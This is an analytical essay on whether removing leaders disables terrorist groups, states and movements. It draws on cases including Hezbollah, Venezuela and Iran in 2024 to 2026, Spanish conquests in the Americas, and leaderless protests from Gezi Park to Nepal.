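Price explains the difference between cartels and terrorist groups well, but he can't test his explanation because his data include no cartels. Most of the evidence on cartels also concerns violence and the supply of drugs, while his results for terrorist groups concern survival. Many cartels may have broken up after losing a leader without a visible change in the price or supply of cocaine.

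### Rules and successors

Money is one thing that makes leaders replaceable, and Jordan's theory proposes two others, bureaucracy and community support. She defines bureaucracy as an administrative staff, a clear chain of authority and rules that people follow whoever is in charge. When a leader dies, members know who takes over, and the files, budgets and routines remain. A supportive community supplies recruits, money and hiding places. It also keeps the group's beliefs alive, so members don't depend on one person to explain what they are fighting for.

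Hamas had both advantages. Israel killed two of its top leaders, Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004. The killings temporarily disrupted Hamas but increased its public support, and it won the Palestinian legislative elections two years later. According to a review of Jordan's book (NDU Press, 2023), attackers targeted Hamas leaders in 81 incidents without destroying the organization. In her Combating Terrorism Center article, Jordan attributes its durability partly to having a hierarchy at the top and loosely connected local networks below. The networks survive a strike on the top, and the hierarchy can appoint someone to direct them again.

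Despite their different results, Price and Jordan would both expect a group with rules and a line of succession to survive the loss of its leader more easily, but they disagree about how many groups have these things. Price thinks most terrorist groups are vulnerable because they lack bureaucracy. Secret groups avoid written rules and membership lists because these would help the police, and leaders who fear a coup have reason not to train a successor. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, prepared nobody to command in his absence, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group's attempt to take power.

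Attacks can push a group to become more formally organized. In Whiteside's account, the American strike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006 helped the movement. It had been part of a loose front of allied groups, but it then became a structured organization with standard procedures for choosing a leader. It attached authority to the office instead of the person and avoided charismatic leaders, whose deaths would do it more harm. After Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, a later leader, died in an American raid in 2019, the group didn't reveal his successor's real name, yet none of its branches abroad withdrew their allegiance.

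In this case, decapitation produced a more hierarchical organization that proved very hard to destroy. This fits poorly with the argument about paralysis, which treats hierarchy as a weakness. Analysts have often warned of the opposite effect, that decapitation would turn hierarchies into scattered cells that are harder to fight.

The statistical evidence for the bureaucracy theory is weaker than the historical evidence, because nobody has measured bureaucracy well across many groups. Jordan relied largely on age and size to measure it, since old and large groups are more likely to have staff and rules. But a group may last 30 years for other reasons, such as skill, luck or a weak opponent, and whatever kept it alive could also help it survive the loss of a leader. Price measured structure only by whether a group had one leader or several, which he admits is a weak test, and found no significant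 effect.

Megan Stewart, another contributor to the Texas National Security Review discussion, raises two further doubts. First, Jordan's later dataset of more than 1,000 cases includes insurgencies that govern territory as well as small underground groups. Insurgencies that govern need administrators and usually have large memberships, so the apparent benefit of bureaucracy may partly come from holding territory. Second, most of the cases come from just nine organizations, many of them Islamist or separatist. These organizations may have survived because repeated attacks taught them to guard their leaders and plan for succession, in which case their beliefs would have contributed little to their survival.

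Still, the studies give good reason to doubt that formal hierarchy makes a group easy to paralyze. A small group with no offices, rules or ranks is highly centralized if one founder makes the plans, knows the donors and inspires the members, even though it may look decentralized. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo lost its direction after the police arrested its leader, and its membership fell by more than 90 percent during the 1990s. A large bureaucracy may formally assign more decisions to the top and still depend much less on who holds the top job.

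The same studies provide very little evidence about groups that have no center, because a movement without leaders can't appear among the cases of decapitation. Johnston thinks analysts have too readily assumed that loose networks are tougher. Cells that seldom communicate may be hard to find, but they also struggle to organize large or sophisticated attacks. His data contain only ten removals of Islamist leaders, too few to show whether cell-based groups fare better or worse than others. These studies have therefore hardly tested the claim that paralysis fails against targets without a center.

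Survival is also a poor measure of strategic capacity. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), Jordan argued that the deaths of bin Laden and other senior figures were unlikely to cause a significant decline in al-Qaeda, and the organization did survive. But Colin Clarke, who reviewed her book, points out that bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, struggled to inspire the same allegiance. Clarke wonders whether bin Laden could have prevented the split that produced Islamic State. A dataset that records only whether a group still exists would count al-Qaeda as a survivor whether or not its new leader could hold it together.

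## Leaders removed from 2024 to 2026: Hezbollah, Venezuela and Iran

Large datasets record whether a group outlived its leader but rarely whether the attacker got what it wanted. Three recent cases allow a closer look. Israel wrecked the communications of Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and funds, and killed its leader in September 2024. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on January 3, 2026. Eight weeks later, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

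| | Hezbollah, 2024 | Venezuela, 2026 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker removed | Communication devices, the leader and his expected successor | The president | The supreme leader and dozens of senior officials |
| Time to a new leader | 32 days | Days | Weeks |
| Did it keep acting? | Yes, on a smaller scale | Yes | Yes, with weaker coordination |
| Did the attacker get its aim? | Largely, for about 15 months | Largely, if the aim was compliance | No, as of early December 2026 |

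Somebody took over within weeks in every case, so the speed of replacement can't explain why the results differed so much.

### Hezbollah

Hezbollah had a firm hierarchy at the top and scattered fighting units below. Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki write in *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) that Hezbollah's 2006 war with Israel showed that such units could withstand attacks on senior leaders.

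Hezbollah gave its members pagers because it feared that Israel could track their phones. Israel sabotaged the pagers, as well as hand-held radios, before Hezbollah received them. On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded, and radios exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. Dispersal gave Hezbollah's units little protection against this attack, because units that never met one another carried equipment from the same source.

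On September 27, 2024, an Israeli airstrike killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah for 32 years. Another strike killed his expected successor, Hashem Safieddine, within a week. Hezbollah named Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, as leader on October 29. During the month without a leader, its units kept firing rockets and fighting the Israeli troops who had entered southern Lebanon.

Nasrallah had insisted that Hezbollah would keep firing until the war in Gaza ended. Under Qassem, it accepted a truce on November 27 while that war continued, and it stayed out of Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. Israel got much of what it wanted. Nobody can say how much of this came from killing leaders, because Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon and destroyed much of Hezbollah's arsenal. Hezbollah's remaining hierarchy probably helped too, because Qassem could accept a truce and make his fighters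 keep it, which leaderless cells could not have done.

The gain was temporary. In March 2026 The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) described Hezbollah as fighting again on Iran's side, with its elite Radwan force moving to the border to block Israeli tanks. Disabling Hezbollah for 15 months was a substantial success if the attacker wanted only a temporary effect, but the campaign had failed if the goal was to eliminate the group.

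### Venezuela

Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days of his capture. Ron MacCammon, a retired American colonel, argues in *The Limits of Leadership Decapitation*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, that Maduro was only one part of a network of commanders, intelligence services, politicians and illicit businesses. Rodríguez removed the defense minister, Vladimir Padrino López, but did not directly challenge Diosdado Cabello, who has great influence over the internal security forces. MacCammon found no sign that the network had fractured.

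The raid failed if judged only by whether the regime survived, but the regime's policy changed. By June, Rodríguez was yielding to the American agenda while keeping her own conditions for a political transition (Nederr, *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU, pero se reserva condiciones*, 2026). President Donald Trump didn't press her on elections. In July he said that Venezuela was not ready for them and praised her performance (Pulzo, *"No están listos"*, 2026). After the two met in September, he praised their oil agreements (Pulzo, *Trump puso sobre la mesa charla con Delcy Rodríguez sobre elecciones*, 2026). In October Rodríguez promised elections, protection for protesters and a review of court cases, but she gave no timetable (Montero, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*, 2026).

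MacCammon is right that the raid did not transform Venezuela. But if Trump mainly wanted a cooperative government, he got one, and the regime's survival helped him. Rodríguez inherited ministries and an army that would carry out her orders, so she could make concessions and deliver on them. A collapsed state could not have signed an oil agreement. Coercion can therefore succeed without paralysis, and in this case paralysis might have prevented it from succeeding.

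### Iran's mosaic defense

Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders for about 20 years. In 2003 an American-led invasion defeated Iraq's highly centralized army in roughly 26 days. Two years later the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from the regular army and tasked with protecting Iran's clerical government, announced a doctrine it called mosaic defense. Its main author was General Mohammad Ali Jafari, who later commanded the Guard. *Iran's Military Doctrine* (Connell, 2010) describes how the Guard then reorganized into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and one for each of the 30 provinces Iran had at the time.

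In *Mosaic Defence* (2026), Mohan, a retired Indian air vice marshal, explains that each command has its own intelligence service, supplies and weapons, and is authorized in advance to act on general instructions when it can't reach Tehran. It can also call up the Basij, a volunteer militia organized down to the neighborhood. Every senior post has several successors already chosen, so killing the holder and the next in line doesn't leave it vacant.

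The commands still belong to a hierarchy. *Inside Iran's Mosaic Defense* (Davidson, 2026) describes three levels. National leaders set the aims of the war, an intermediate level coordinates each region and allocates resources, and the provincial commands carry out operations. Orders are sent down and reports sent back up for as long as communications last. Iran is therefore a poor example of a target without a center.

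Iran's planners had also designed mosaic defense for a ground invasion. In Connell's account, the regular army would meet the invading force first, and the Guard and Basij would then ambush its supply lines in the mountains and cities. An American military assessment, *Iran Likely To Employ Varied External, Internal Defensive Strategies in LSCO* (2025), also treated mosaic defense as guerrilla warfare inside Iran. It placed long-range missiles, drones and allied militias under a separate strategy, "forward defense." But the 2026 war began with air attacks, and Iran responded mainly by firing missiles and drones across its borders.

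### Iran after February 28

The opening strikes killed Khamenei, Guard commander Mohammad Pakpour and dozens of other senior figures. Iran soon fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and energy facilities in the Persian Gulf. *Constrained Shield* (Little, 2026), a paper by an American colonel, notes that Iran hit all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. On March 1 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given beforehand (quoted in RFE/RL, *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, 2026).

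An interim council ran the country at first. Within weeks, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had been wounded in the strike that killed his father. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks* (2026) reported that nobody had seen Mojtaba in public since the strike, that Araghchi had never met him, and that a committee of six had led the nuclear negotiations. Even so, Sleiman's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that Mojtaba appointed new top commanders in early August, most of them hardliners.

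Iran thus filled its highest post quickly, but the post may no longer work as it did. According to Little, the elder Khamenei was the arbiter who balanced the system's factions, and decisions have since moved toward military and security bodies. In *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, Bucy (2026), a former CIA analyst, likewise thinks that power has shifted to military hardliners around the son, who favor more aggressive tactics and lack the father's caution. Killing the leader changed Iran's strategy, but in the opposite direction to what the attackers wanted.

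The war has not ended. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but within two weeks they were trading strikes in the Gulf. On June 28 an American official said both sides had agreed to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026). By July 10 Trump was saying the ceasefire was over but talks would continue, according to CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026). A round of talks with Qatari mediators ended around the start of November without a breakthrough, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026).

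In early December the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that they had not returned to the intense fighting of the first weeks. On December 1 Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Three days later, Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* (2026). By then, an American naval blockade of Iranian ports had redirected 163 vessels.

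Observers disagree about who has gained. In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) argued that Iran was dictating the terms of peace because it could disrupt shipping through the strait and had made the war costly for its neighbors. *Survival Is Not Strength* (Mina, 2026) had already warned against treating endurance as victory, since a state can keep its institutions running while losing public trust and relying increasingly on coercion. Events since July fit Mina's view better. Iran can still attack tankers, but it has not obtained the terms it wants or ended the blockade.

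### Why Iran kept fighting

Two things need explaining, and they may have different causes. Iran's forces kept firing after losing their commanders, and its government did not fall.

The Soufan Center credits decentralization for the continued firing. Araghchi's statements support this, especially his explanation that units the government could not reach directly had struck Oman by mistake. But he had reasons to say so whether or not it was true, since he could use it to excuse an attack on a neutral neighbor and to signal to Iran's attackers that killing more leaders would be useless. Mohan treats such statements as both an accurate description of the design and deliberate messaging.

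The 31 commands had existed since about 2008, but they did not keep Iran's response coherent when Israel attacked in June 2025. Israel killed the Guard's commander, Hossein Salami, and, according to an explainer from the Institute for the Study of War, the heads of the general staff and the headquarters for wartime operations. Andre Carvalho and Joao Rego report in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that posts stood vacant and missile salvos became less coordinated over the 12 days. Destroyed launchers probably account for some of the loss of coordination. Still, Iran had the same structure eight months later and performed much better after heavier losses, so the structure alone can't explain the improvement.

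Carvalho and Rego suggest that Iran had learned from the first war and that the American military build-up before the second gave it time to plan. Davidson's evidence also points to planning. The first retaliation came too quickly and over too wide an area to look like improvisation by provincial commanders, so it probably followed prepared strike plans. Davidson thought the pattern of attacks in the following weeks suggested that orders from the center were still getting through. However, prepared plans and pre-delegation overlap, because a commander who has lost contact with Tehran can use a plan written in advance to decide what to attack.

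It is also unclear how much the provincial commands contributed to the missile attacks. Mohan says each command has its own stock of missiles and drones, but Little reports that the Guard's Aerospace Force, a national branch, controls the ballistic missiles. If Little is right, many of Iran's most important attacks came from outside the 31 commands. Decentralization may then have mattered less than is commonly thought, and the dispersal of launchers and crews within one branch may have mattered more.

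The government survived for more political reasons. Toprani and Prochnicki emphasize that power was already spread among the Guard, the regular army, the Basij, the clergy and provincial authorities, and that members of the Guard and Basij in particular would lose their livelihoods and positions if the regime fell. Yeganeh adds that killing a leader doesn't create a force able to take his place. A coup needs officers and politicians willing to cooperate, and an uprising needs an organized network. Protests had spread across Iran in late 2025, but no organized rival was ready to take power when Khamenei died.

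Both explanations fit the facts, and they are hard to separate because strong institutions also prevent rivals from organizing. Neither requires a mosaic of provincial commands. The comparison with Iraq in 2003, which inspired the doctrine, is also weaker than it looks, because American troops captured Baghdad and nobody has sent an army to Tehran. Iran's ground defenses, the part of the system that most resembles a leaderless network, have not yet faced the invasion they were designed to resist.

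### The costs of pre-delegation

To keep firing, Iran needs only one of its 31 commands in working order. To stop firing, it needs all 31 to obey. By the same arithmetic as for spare copies of an archive, an attack that disables each command independently with probability 0.9 still leaves at least one working 96 percent of the time. Now suppose that all 31 are intact and that each obeys a ceasefire with probability 0.98. The chance that every one of them obeys is

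0.98³¹ ≈ 0.53.

Real commanders do not decide independently, since one clear order may persuade them all. But the calculation shows why a design that works very well for continuing a war can make the war harder to end.

Connell warned in 2010 that decentralizing the Guard could lead to unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf. The strikes on Oman, if Araghchi described them truthfully, are an example. Other cases are less certain. Turkey said it intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on March 4, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport the next day. RFE/RL reports that the head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Errors by isolated units would explain these incidents, but so would faulty navigation or orders that Iran did not want to admit.

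Eitan Charnoff, a consultant based in the Gulf, goes further in *No One Behind the Wheel* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026), arguing partly from a hypothetical scenario that nobody can steer a force with pre-delegated authority out of a conflict. Later events count against the strongest form of this claim. Iran negotiated, signed a memorandum and fought much less intensely afterward, so somebody could still restrain most of its forces. The strikes that continued may show that Tehran has imperfect control, but Shuker and Milburn see them as part of a deliberate strategy, and Bucy also finds Iran's conduct broadly coherent.

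Isolated units are also less effective. The terrorism researcher Colin Clarke told RFE/RL that they would be harder to find and destroy but would not achieve "critical mass," and that inexperienced ones would fall into confusion. Mohan cites analysts who saw coordinated salvos give way to sporadic launches as the campaign went on. Davidson suggests instead that missile crews staggered their fire to protect their launchers and save ammunition. Davidson expected logistics to be the hardest test of the system, because commands that make their own decisions still depend on shared factories, fuel and transport.

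Iran can still hurt others but is much less able to protect itself. Little estimates that Israel destroyed about 120 air-defense systems in June 2025, roughly a third of Iran's total. The 2026 campaign destroyed or disabled many more, sank much of the regular navy and damaged airfields. Missiles, drones and small naval forces under the Guard survived better. Iran is far from paralyzed, but an attacker who wanted only to weaken its defenses would have had considerable success.

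### When removing a leader brings down a regime

Toprani and Prochnicki published their essay in May 2026, while people were debating why Khamenei's death had not brought down his government. They propose that a regime is vulnerable if authority is concentrated in the leader, if powerful people are losing their commitment to the system, and if it has no tested way to choose a successor. Defeat in war can weaken a regime in all three ways, but somebody must also be ready to take advantage of that weakness.

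Their examples include Athens, which survived the death of Pericles in 429 BC but abandoned his cautious strategy against Sparta. His successors took risks that ended in disaster. The Soviet Union survived Stalin's death in 1953 because the Communist Party and the security services held together, but within three years Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin and reversed major policies. Nazi Germany is their one clear case of collapse. Its rival agencies depended on access to Hitler, and resistance ended almost at once after his suicide in April 1945.

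The German case is weak evidence because Soviet troops were already fighting in the center of Berlin when Hitler died, and the regime would have fallen within days or weeks anyway. Toprani and Prochnicki call it an extreme outlier and acknowledge that every plausible case of collapse came in a total war. They also discuss the failed plot of July 1944, in which German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. The bomb was meant only to start the coup, and the plotters also had plans to mobilize the reserve army and a new leadership ready to take over. The essay's conditions are sensible, but there are too few collapses to tell which of them are necessary.

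The framework correctly implies that the political systems of Venezuela and Iran would both survive, since each had institutions with a stake in the system and a way to replace its leader. The two successors acted differently, which the framework was not designed to predict.

One likely reason for the difference is what the remaining leaders expected to happen if they gave in. Rodríguez could comply and stay in office, with Trump's public support. Iran's surviving leaders heard Trump demand unconditional surrender after a strike had killed their colleagues and relatives, and Bucy thinks they came to see themselves as "dead men walking." People who expect to die either way have little reason to yield. Venezuela and Iran also differ in ideology, military strength and the scale of the attack, so two cases can't establish the cause. But an attacker who hopes to coerce a government after removing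 its leader has to leave someone in charge who can safely comply.

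## Histories of decentralized peoples and movements

The best-known evidence that decentralized targets survive comes from the Spanish conquest of the Americas. In *The Starfish and the Spider*, Brafman and Beckstrom contrast the Aztec and Inca empires, which fell soon after Spaniards seized their rulers, with the Apache, who held out against Spain for two centuries. They attribute this to the Apache's leaders, called nant'ans, who led by example and could not compel anyone to follow them. If the Spaniards killed one, another took his place.

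The contrast is real, but historians explain much of it in other ways.

### The fall of two empires

Hernán Cortés entered the Aztec capital of Tenochtitlan in November 1519. By his own account, he soon took its ruler, Moctezuma, captive and governed through him. In June 1520, however, the Aztecs revolted against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died, but the Aztecs kept fighting under his brother Cuitláhuac and drove Cortés out of the city, inflicting heavy losses.

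Smallpox then killed Cuitláhuac and many other people in the city. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala, Texcoco and other cities, and took Tenochtitlan after a siege of nearly three months. The historian Matthew Restall ranks disease and native disunity above Spanish weapons as causes of the conquest. The empire was less centralized than Brafman and Beckstrom's account suggests. Local kings mostly kept their thrones and paid tribute, so many could change sides and bring their own armies.

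The Inca case is closer to paralysis. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. From captivity, Atahualpa ordered his subjects to collect a ransom and his generals not to attack, and they largely obeyed until the Spaniards executed him eight months later. But he had just won a civil war, and many of his enemies helped the invaders.

Pizarro then crowned a puppet emperor, Túpac Huallpa, who died within months. Pizarro replaced him with Manco Inca, expecting another puppet. In 1536 Manco raised a large army and besieged Cusco for most of a year. When the siege failed, he withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba and ruled an independent Inca state there. The state was a hereditary monarchy, and it survived Manco's murder by Spanish fugitives in the 1540s. Three of his sons ruled it after him, until the Spaniards captured and executed Túpac Amaru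 in 1572.

### The Mapuche and the Apache

The Mapuche of southern Chile are better evidence for the network argument than the Apache. Their kin groups ran their own affairs without a king and chose war leaders, called toqui, when they needed to fight together. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had led the party that captured the Inca ruler Túpac Amaru. Within a few years they had driven the Spaniards out of seven towns south of the Biobío River. Spain recognized the river as a frontier in 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until Chile's army occupied their land between 1861 and 1883.

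The Mapuche adopted the horse, combined their forces for large campaigns and held dozens of formal peace conferences with Spanish governors. They could negotiate without a permanent center because they had customs for choosing who would speak and fight for them. The Spanish colony was also resilient. The Mapuche killed Chile's first governor in 1553 and another governor later, and the Spaniards replaced both.

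The Apache also negotiated with Spain, and from the 1780s around 2,000 of them settled near Spanish forts in exchange for food. Spain also had less reason to conquer the Apache than the Aztecs or Incas, because the Apache's dry country had no tribute-paying cities to take over. Spain's weaker motive may explain the Apache's long independence as much as the way they were organized does.

The United States wanted all the Apache on reservations, and the army recruited Apache scouts to find the people who refused. No Apache leader could surrender for everyone or forbid others to join the army. By 1886 about 5,000 soldiers were hunting Geronimo's band of fewer than 40. Two scouts found Geronimo, and an officer told him that the government was sending the rest of his people, the Chiricahua Apache, to Florida. He surrendered in September. The government deported about 500 Chiricahua, including former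 scouts, and held them as prisoners of war for 27 years.

Brafman and Beckstrom argue instead that Americans gave cattle to the nant'ans, who gained power by deciding who received them, and that this made Apache society hierarchical enough to control. But most of the reservation herds date from the twentieth century, after the fighting had ended. The earlier defeat did not require a hierarchy, because the army used Apache scouts to find the last fighters while the government removed the community that could have sheltered them and supplied recruits.

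Both peoples are famous because they held out for so long. The Taíno of Hispaniola, who had several chiefs and no overall ruler, lost their independence within about 12 years of Columbus's arrival. Suppose an empire attacks 100 leaderless peoples and ten are still independent a century later. A book about only those ten would make the success rate look like 100 percent. Historians are unlikely to overlook the fall of a great empire. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Leaders Count on Self-Organisation?* describes the same bias in comparisons with ant colonies. The ants' way of organizing looks clever partly because natural selection eliminated the colonies whose rules worked badly.

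### Where strategy comes from

Geronimo's band evaded thousands of soldiers for months but could not change what was happening to the rest of the Chiricahua. A group can be good at surviving but have little strategic capacity, or the reverse.

Marshall Ganz (2010), in *Leading Change*, defines strategy as turning what a group has "into what we need to get what we want". Ganz, who organized California farmworkers before becoming a scholar, uses "strategic capacity" for the conditions that make good strategy likely. He identifies three:

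- Motivation, which keeps people working on a problem after the obvious answers have failed.
- Relevant knowledge, including practical skills and familiarity with supporters and opponents.
- Ways of learning, such as open discussion among people with different experience.

His main example is a meeting in February 1966. Grape workers led by Cesar Chavez had been on strike for five months, and a boycott of Schenley Industries, a liquor company that owned vineyards, had achieved nothing. The leaders spent three days looking for a new approach. Somebody proposed that workers camp outside Schenley's headquarters in New York. Others suggested going there by bus and holding rallies on the way, then marching there instead, then marching to San Francisco because New York was too far. Chavez asked why not go to Sacramento and pressure the governor, who was up for reelection. Lent was approaching,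 so he also proposed making the march a pilgrimage, arriving on Easter Sunday.

The march began on March 17. Schenley signed a union contract a few days before it reached Sacramento.

No single person had thought of the whole plan. Ganz argues that a team usually develops strategy better than one leader, especially if it includes both insiders and outsiders. But he says its discussions must be authoritative, meaning they produce decisions the movement will follow. A movement with a team like this is less vulnerable to decapitation than one that relies on a single strategist, because several people understand the plan.

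Marshall Ganz was at the meeting and quotes his own notes, so this is an insider's account of a success. According to his website, campaigns among farmworkers by the Teamsters and by an organizing committee of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, failed in the same period. That allows some comparison, but a few campaigns in one industry can't show how much of the difference in outcomes came from strategy.

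His figures for the Grange, a farmers' organization of the late nineteenth century, show how a group can have a center without depending on a few leaders. It had 450,000 members and 77,775 leadership posts, about one for every six members, and all but 527 of the posts were local. The Grange could set national aims and still had tens of thousands of members with leadership experience.

### Leaders nobody chose

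Jo Freeman (1972) argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that groups that refuse to appoint leaders usually get them anyway. She drew on the American women's liberation movement, many of whose groups rejected formal structure on principle. In her account, a few friends within a group would talk between meetings, share information and reach a common view, without needing to conspire. Other members found that decisions had already been made, and they could not remove the friends from office because the friends held none.

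The movement also acquired spokeswomen it had not chosen. Reporters wanted to know its positions, and if it named nobody to explain them, they asked women who were already well known. Other members resented and attacked these "stars", some of whom left the movement. The stars who stayed had less reason to care what the other members wanted.

A group run by a circle of friends may look like a ring when it is closer to a star, like a small terrorist group built around its founder. Losing those friends could do more harm than losing an elected committee, because the group would have no rule for replacing them.

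Freeman thought unstructured groups were good for discussing members' lives and could manage a task such as a newsletter if four conditions held. The task had to be specific, the group small and fairly similar in background, communication constant, and every job within the ability of more than one person, so that members were replaceable. Groups doing such tasks worked best with about five people, or perhaps 15 in overlapping teams. Freeman argued that, in practice, only formal organizations such as the National Organization for Women could start a national campaign, and the unstructured groups could only decide whether to join.

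Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974), calling Freeman's article destructive and defending small leaderless groups. Part of the disagreement is about what groups are for, since one that exists for mutual support may reasonably accept being bad at national politics. Freeman also based her case on observing one movement and did not count how many groups developed hidden elites.

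More recent evidence supports this. INSEAD Knowledge describes organizations that replace managers with votes recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Data on thousands of them show influence becoming concentrated again, often because a few people accumulate the tokens that carry votes. Unlike friendship, tokens can be bought, so the mechanism differs, but in both cases abolishing formal rank allowed another kind of rank to develop.

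### Movements that grow too fast

Social media let a movement assemble a huge crowd before it has learned to make decisions. In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gives the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul as an example. When the government made the protesters an offer, they discussed it in long open forums that had no way to reach a binding decision. Some wanted to declare victory and leave one tent as a symbol, while others suspected a trick. People began acting on their own, and some took down tents while their neighbors stayed put. Police cleared the park within hours of a speech in which the prime minister told the protesters to leave.

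Gezi Park survived, at least for a time, but the protesters made no progress toward their wider aims of freer media and more representative government. The ruling party comfortably won the next two major elections.

Tufekci calls this difficulty "tactical freeze." The crowd has agreed only on the tactic or demand that first brought it together, so it keeps returning to that. Earlier movements had to spend months arranging transport and printing leaflets, tedious work that taught people to delegate, settle disputes and trust one another. Tufekci compares movements without this experience to climbers who have had someone else carry their bags and lack the muscle they need when the route becomes harder.

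Having no leader protected the protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square in 2011. President Hosni Mubarak's government invited Wael Ghonim, the founder of an influential Facebook page, to the presidential palace, probably to buy him off or frighten him. Ghonim had no authority over the square, so he could not have sold out the protest. But when the army removed Mubarak and took power, nobody could bargain with the generals on the protesters' behalf either. Most people went home within days, and the country eventually returned to military rule.

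Ghonim also had the experience Freeman described. Attacks from within the movement were so stressful that he stayed off social media for two years.

Large crowds may also frighten governments less than they once did. Working Library's *Tactical freeze* quotes Tufekci's point that movements that form easily often fail to signal that they can threaten those in power. Unlike a march that took a year to prepare, one prepared in a weekend may not be evidence of an organization behind it.

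Tufekci contrasts these movements with the American civil rights movement, which shifted from boycotts to sit-ins, freedom rides and marches, and whose members were willing to follow decisions they had argued over. Some newer movements are exceptions. In Spain, a small group of activists founded the party Podemos despite resistance from others. They could do this partly because nobody had the authority to stop them.

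Better organization might not have saved the Egyptian revolution. The Muslim Brotherhood was highly organized and won the parliamentary and presidential elections that followed, but the army overthrew its president in 2013 and crushed the organization. Strategic capacity helps a movement use its opportunities, but some opponents leave it very few.

### Who decided what came next

Hong Kong's protesters largely avoided a tactical freeze in 2019. They organized through online forums and messaging groups, and switched between marches, sit-ins, strikes and brief protests that moved before police could surround them. The government suspended the extradition bill that had started the protests and later withdrew it. By then the movement had five demands, including an inquiry into the police and free elections, under the slogan "not one less", and no one could offer to end the protests in return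 for only some of them.

In November 2019, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of Hong Kong's 18 district councils. In June 2020, the Chinese government imposed a national security law that ended the opposition's ability to seek change through elections, and police used it to arrest many leading opposition politicians. Recognized leaders might have secured an inquiry into the police in 2019 in exchange for calming the protests, but probably no form of organization could have forced Beijing to accept free elections.

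In Sudan, neighborhood groups called resistance committees helped organize the protests that led the army to remove President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. In June, security forces killed more than 100 people at a sit-in in the capital, and the authorities cut off the internet. The committees spread word door to door, and on June 30 enormous crowds filled the streets. The turnout is strong evidence that local groups can act together without electronic communication when they know what they want to do.

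The Forces of Freedom and Change, a coalition of parties, unions and professional groups, negotiated with Sudan's generals. In August 2019 it agreed to share power with them, but they seized full control in October 2021. The committees refused to bargain with the generals and kept protesting. They also wrote charters for a civilian government, which shows that leaderless groups can make plans. But agreeing on a joint version took about a year, and by then civilian parties were working on another deal with the army. In April 2023 the army and a rival paramilitary force went to war. Many committee members turned to running kitchens and clinics, so the local networks survived, but the armed forces decided the country's future.

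Events moved much faster in Nepal. On September 8, 2025, young people protested against corruption and a social media ban, and police killed 19 people. The prime minister resigned the next day as crowds burned government buildings. Protesters then debated a successor on Discord, an online chat service, in a group with more than 100,000 members. A few thousand voted, and they favored Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. After talks involving the president, the army chief and protest representatives, Karki took office on September 12 with a mandate to hold elections within six months.

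The vote was a rough way to choose a prime minister. Anyone could join the chat, even from abroad, and an established charity, Hami Nepal, ran it. Still, the vote gave the protesters a name to propose while the president and army were looking for one. The long-term choice passed to voters and to parties that could field candidates.

Protesters in Madagascar had less influence. Demonstrations over water and power cuts began on September 25, 2025. In October an elite army unit joined them, President Andry Rajoelina fled, and the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, became president. The youth movement complained that he chose a prime minister without consulting it.

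In both countries, a loose movement helped bring down a government within weeks, and soldiers then had a large say in what replaced it. People can remove a government by agreeing only on what they reject, but replacing it requires a choice among alternatives, which favors whoever can decide quickly. Nepal's protesters came closest to choosing the new government themselves, because they found a way to decide in days. Both movements were unusually successful. Youth protests in Indonesia, Kenya and Morocco in 2025 left the governments in place.

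### Secret networks and mixed structures

Unlike protesters, who can at least debate in public, members of a secret network have to coordinate while hiding from the police and often from one another. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that such networks are weaker than their reputation suggests, because the arrangements that help them survive also make it harder to act together. Splitting into isolated cells, for instance, limits what an informer can reveal but also stops one cell from learning from another's mistakes.

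The need for trust also limits growth. Members recruit friends and relatives because they can't safely rely on strangers. In one sample from Italy's Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, about 70 percent of recruits already had a friend in the group. A network can grow faster by linking up with other groups, but those groups may have different aims.

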